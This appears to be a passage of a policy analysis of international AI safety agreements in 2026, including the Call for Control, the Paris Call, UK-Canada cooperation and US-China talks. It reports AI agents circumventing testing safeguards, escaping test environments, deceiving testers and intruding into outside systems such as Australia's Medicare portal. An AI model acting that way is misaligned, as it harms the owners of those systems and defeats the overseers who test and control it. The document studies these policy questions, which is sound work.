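Companies may hesitate to write candid reports because a regulator or an injured customer could use the reports against them in court. GovAI proposes testing legal protection for early reporting, but too much protection could let a careless developer escape responsibility. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that disclosure was currently at their own discretion and that they would welcome a duty to report.

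## Has cooperation spread from cyber to other AI risks?

Cooperation has spread only in part. In autumn 2026, groups of governments made new promises about loss of control and, more briefly, about chemical and biological misuse. The promises were not legally binding, and no agreement was signed by all five governments whose cyber agencies had issued the June call to action. The United States instead pursued a communication channel with China and a declaration on supply chains. The new attention to other risks probably came more from the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, than from the earlier work on cyber security.

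### Canada's meeting and a proposed testing board

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of ministers on AI safety on 18 September. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that he met ministers from the G20, a forum of major economies that includes China, Russia and the United States. But the British and Canadian governments later described it as a meeting of "like-minded ministers", which suggests a smaller group. No communiqué or list of participants appears to be public, so there is no evidence that the meeting produced any commitments.

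Four days later, Solomon discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested the board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon wanted the new board to evaluate AI models before release and check that they work as intended.

That would be more intrusive than the work of the original board, which does not inspect individual banks. If testers found that a model had tried to escape its test environment, a board that could only make recommendations could advise the developer to hold the model back, but the developer's government would have to decide whether to order it. Nobody had launched such a board when Solomon described the plan in September. When asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and to Canada's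 funding for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

### The Call for Control

On 21 September, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission supported it. *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) lists Australia, Canada and Germany among the endorsing countries, but no other member of the Five Eyes or the G7.

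The leaders were mainly concerned about people losing control of AI. They wrote that capable systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". A cyber agency would recognise most of this as hacking, but here the AI systems had gone beyond their instructions.

They asked for action from three groups:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
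- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

None of this is binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders did not specify the thresholds or create a testing regime. Testing will become mandatory only where governments write it into their own laws. The United States, China, Britain and France, which are home to most leading developers, had not signed the Call at launch. A government that did sign could still require testing for any model sold in its market, though such a rule would give the European Union far more leverage than Iceland.

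The day after the launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. By contrast, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but argued that the situation was urgent and required practical solutions.

### The British and Canadian partnership

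The agreement that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October is less ambitious and more practical. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), it covers three areas.

The first is security standards, which the two governments want to make compatible so that each can recognise practices the other has approved. A company that had secured its models to a British standard might then avoid a second, slightly different check in Canada.

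Britain and Canada also plan to share more information, including sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels. Their partnership covers the risks of frontier AI in general, not only cyber attacks, so if British testers found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, they could tell Canada through the same channels.

The governments promised to regularly exchange information about model capabilities and evaluation methods. They agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, so either side could drop those plans without breaking a promise.

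The renewed agreement is the clearest public case of an established security partnership supporting wider work on AI. The governments wrote that it builds on their national security partnership, and they cited the Five Eyes statement of June. But they also traced the agreement to a partnership on the science of AI safety that they announced in May 2024, so their AI institutes would have had reason to work together even if the cyber agencies had never issued the statement.

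### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, researchers and company executives by video on 9 November. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security names more risks than the other autumn agreements. Its signatories want to evaluate frontier models, focusing particularly on misuse for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. That focus does not include job losses.

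Six governments signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. BetaKit reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but their countries were not listed as signatories that day. The declaration remained open, so others may have joined later.

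The signatories' most useful promise was to publish their non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and create a public repository. It could hold test procedures, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. A small institute in Norway could then repeat a French test on a newer model and compare the scores without having to work out how the French had run it. The signatories also saw a role for the International Network in making results comparable.

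The repository may help with some risks much more than others, because governments can leave out whatever they consider sensitive. Britain published cyber results from its 2024 joint tests with the United States but withheld its biology findings. If the Paris signatories do the same, the repository will contain plenty about cyber tests but little about biological ones.

The signatories also promised to improve early warning of serious incidents, especially cyber attacks and loss of control, according to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Developers are to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluation and prepare ways to shut models down. An early warning could have helped Australia, which learned of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into its Medicare portal only 84 days later. But the French presidency's announcement included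 no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The declaration's effect also depends on each country's own rules. The signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the main authority is American, and the American review of new models is voluntary. This part of the declaration may therefore require little of them beyond what they have already agreed to do.

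Britain's absence from the first list is harder to explain than America's, because Burnham joined the meeting and offered AISI's help. He also plans to make AI a central subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He may have preferred to save new commitments for that presidency, but the British government does not appear to have given its reasons.

### What Washington pursued instead

At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash,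 and who will communicate for each side.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose AI agents from an American company enter the computers of a Chinese power grid during a test. Chinese officials might take this for a military attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. Even a phone line would let American officials explain what had happened, provided the company had told them.

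Bessent also said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Paris signatories wanted to do something similar among themselves. Washington was therefore willing to discuss AI testing with a rival, even while Trump opposed international regulation. A bilateral exchange lets each government decide what to share and gives no outside body a say over American companies.

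Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi more generally, on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Without a common text, it is hard to know how much the two sides agreed on.

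The United States' work with its allies concentrated on supply chains. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the materials, chips and other technology behind AI. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration, which uses the American term "super intelligence". For some participants this means artificial intelligence, according to a footnote in the text.

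The San Francisco Declaration mainly covers threats from hostile outsiders, such as stealing sensitive technology or gaining control of a port or data network that the AI industry depends on. It does not address model testing or models that escape human control. Protection against theft could still reduce AI-enabled cyber risk, because a thief who copied a closed model could run it without the developer's safeguards.

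The ten governments resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, including one on AI security and resilience. That group might take up cyber attacks, but the declaration gives it no specific tasks or deadlines. The signatories affirm that protecting these technologies is "a shared endeavor" without saying what each must contribute.

In June, 35 countries backed Washington's approach by signing a Pax Silica declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were already members of the initiative, and all three later signed the Call for Control and the Paris Call. They evidently saw no contradiction between securing the supply of AI and asking for stronger checks on it.

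### Who signed what

The table covers the nine countries that belong to the Five Eyes, the G7 or both. It counts only signatures at the launch of each agreement.

| Country | Call for Control | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | No | No, but expected to sign later |
| Italy | No | No | No |
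| Japan | No | No | Yes |
| New Zealand | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No | Yes |

Canada was the only one of the nine to sign both agreements on the safety of AI models. New Zealand took part in all three of the Five Eyes' joint texts on cyber security in 2026 but signed none of the autumn agreements. Its record suggests that a country may trust its allies' warnings about hackers without wanting to join them in overseeing AI developers.

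### Does cyber cooperation help with other risks?

Cyber cooperation could help governments work together on other AI risks because officials can reuse their contacts, secure channels and testing methods. The British and Canadian governments come closest to endorsing this view publicly, since they based their AI partnership partly on their security ties. Chris Meserole advised Congress to build on trusted relationships, which also fits this view, though he was discussing channels between companies and government in the United States. None of them claimed that joint work on cyber had led to cooperation on biology or loss of control.

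Some skills from cyber testing transfer to tests for other risks. To test whether a model will copy itself without permission, a tester also has to choose a token limit, record what the model does and check whether a failure came from faulty software. Institutes practised all of this in their joint cyber tests. But they had started their joint work with mathematics and reading problems, so they might have learned much the same lessons without any cyber tasks.

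The opposite worry is that cyber work draws attention to the threats security agencies already understand. An official who has spent her career tracking hostile states may pay more attention to a stolen password than to a model that deceived its testers. Blomquist and colleagues come closest to this view when they warn about a national security framing, but they do not criticise joint cyber work itself. No prominent critic appears to have argued that the cyber agreements of 2026 crowded out work on other dangers.

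By autumn 2026, within three months of the June call to action, governments were paying more attention to loss of control while continuing their work on cyber. This does not fit a simple version of the worry that focusing on cyber draws attention away from other AI risks. Washington did narrow its own list of AI risks, but it did so in June 2025, a year before the call, so the call cannot have caused the narrowing.

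Work on cyber could still be crowding out work on other risks without public texts showing it. These texts show what leaders are willing to sign, but not how many scientists an institute assigns to each risk. If a government moved ten biologists' salaries to a new cyber range, its next declaration might still list both biological and cyber risks. Figures on staff and spending by risk would be better evidence than the wording of declarations.

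### Cause or only order?

The agreements on other risks came after the joint cyber texts, but the cyber texts did not necessarily cause them. Governments had been discussing biological misuse and loss of control since 2023, and ministers at Seoul promised in 2024 to work on both. To some extent, governments were returning to these subjects in 2026.

The leaders' explanations suggest that incidents mattered more than joint work by cyber agencies. In the Call for Control, they cited AI systems that had broken into real systems. The Paris signatories listed earlier efforts they had built on. The list included the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting at Évian and the Call for Control, but no joint text by cyber agencies. Australia also had a direct reason to act. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese endorsed the Call 11 days after OpenAI emailed his government about the Medicare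 breach.

The choice of leaders also suggests that cyber cooperation was not the main cause of the new work. Finland and Norway launched the Call, and heads of government took the lead rather than cyber agencies. Finland was not among the 18 countries whose agencies had endorsed the 2023 cyber guidelines. If cyber cooperation had been the main cause, the Five Eyes would have been the obvious group to start the work.

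But the incidents alone do not explain the timing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems in mid-July, yet in late August the Five Eyes ministers still described AI's dangers in terms of malicious users. Much of the public alarm came in September. On 8 September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and within days the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Such warnings had largely faded from the headlines before that week, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). The annual September gathering of leaders at the UN was also a convenient occasion for a joint statement.

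The warnings were controversial. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called numerical estimates of the chance of extinction misleading and said that a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the standard for everyone. Cohere still signed the Paris Call, whose signatories promise independent evaluation. So governments and companies could agree on testing even if they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is.

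The uneven progress across risks also suggests that trust and secure channels were not the main cause. Cooperation advanced most on loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents illustrated. The Paris Call included biological misuse, but there is still no detailed joint guidance on it, and cooperation on jobs advanced very little. If trust and secure channels had been the main cause, cooperation on biological misuse should have advanced at least as much as on loss of control, because security services have long worked together on biological weapons. They may have done more in secret, so this evidence is only suggestive.

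Cyber cooperation probably made some of the new work easier, but it probably wasn't why governments began it. It may help most with loss of control, because an AI agent that escapes its limits often does so by hacking, and cyber agencies know how to investigate an intrusion. They can help much less with testing whether a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. The tests that Britain and Canada are exploring could provide better evidence of whether cyber cooperation helps with other risks. If the two institutes use their Five Eyes channels to share biology results they would not publish, cyber and intelligence ties will have helped with a risk that the summer's incidents did not involve.
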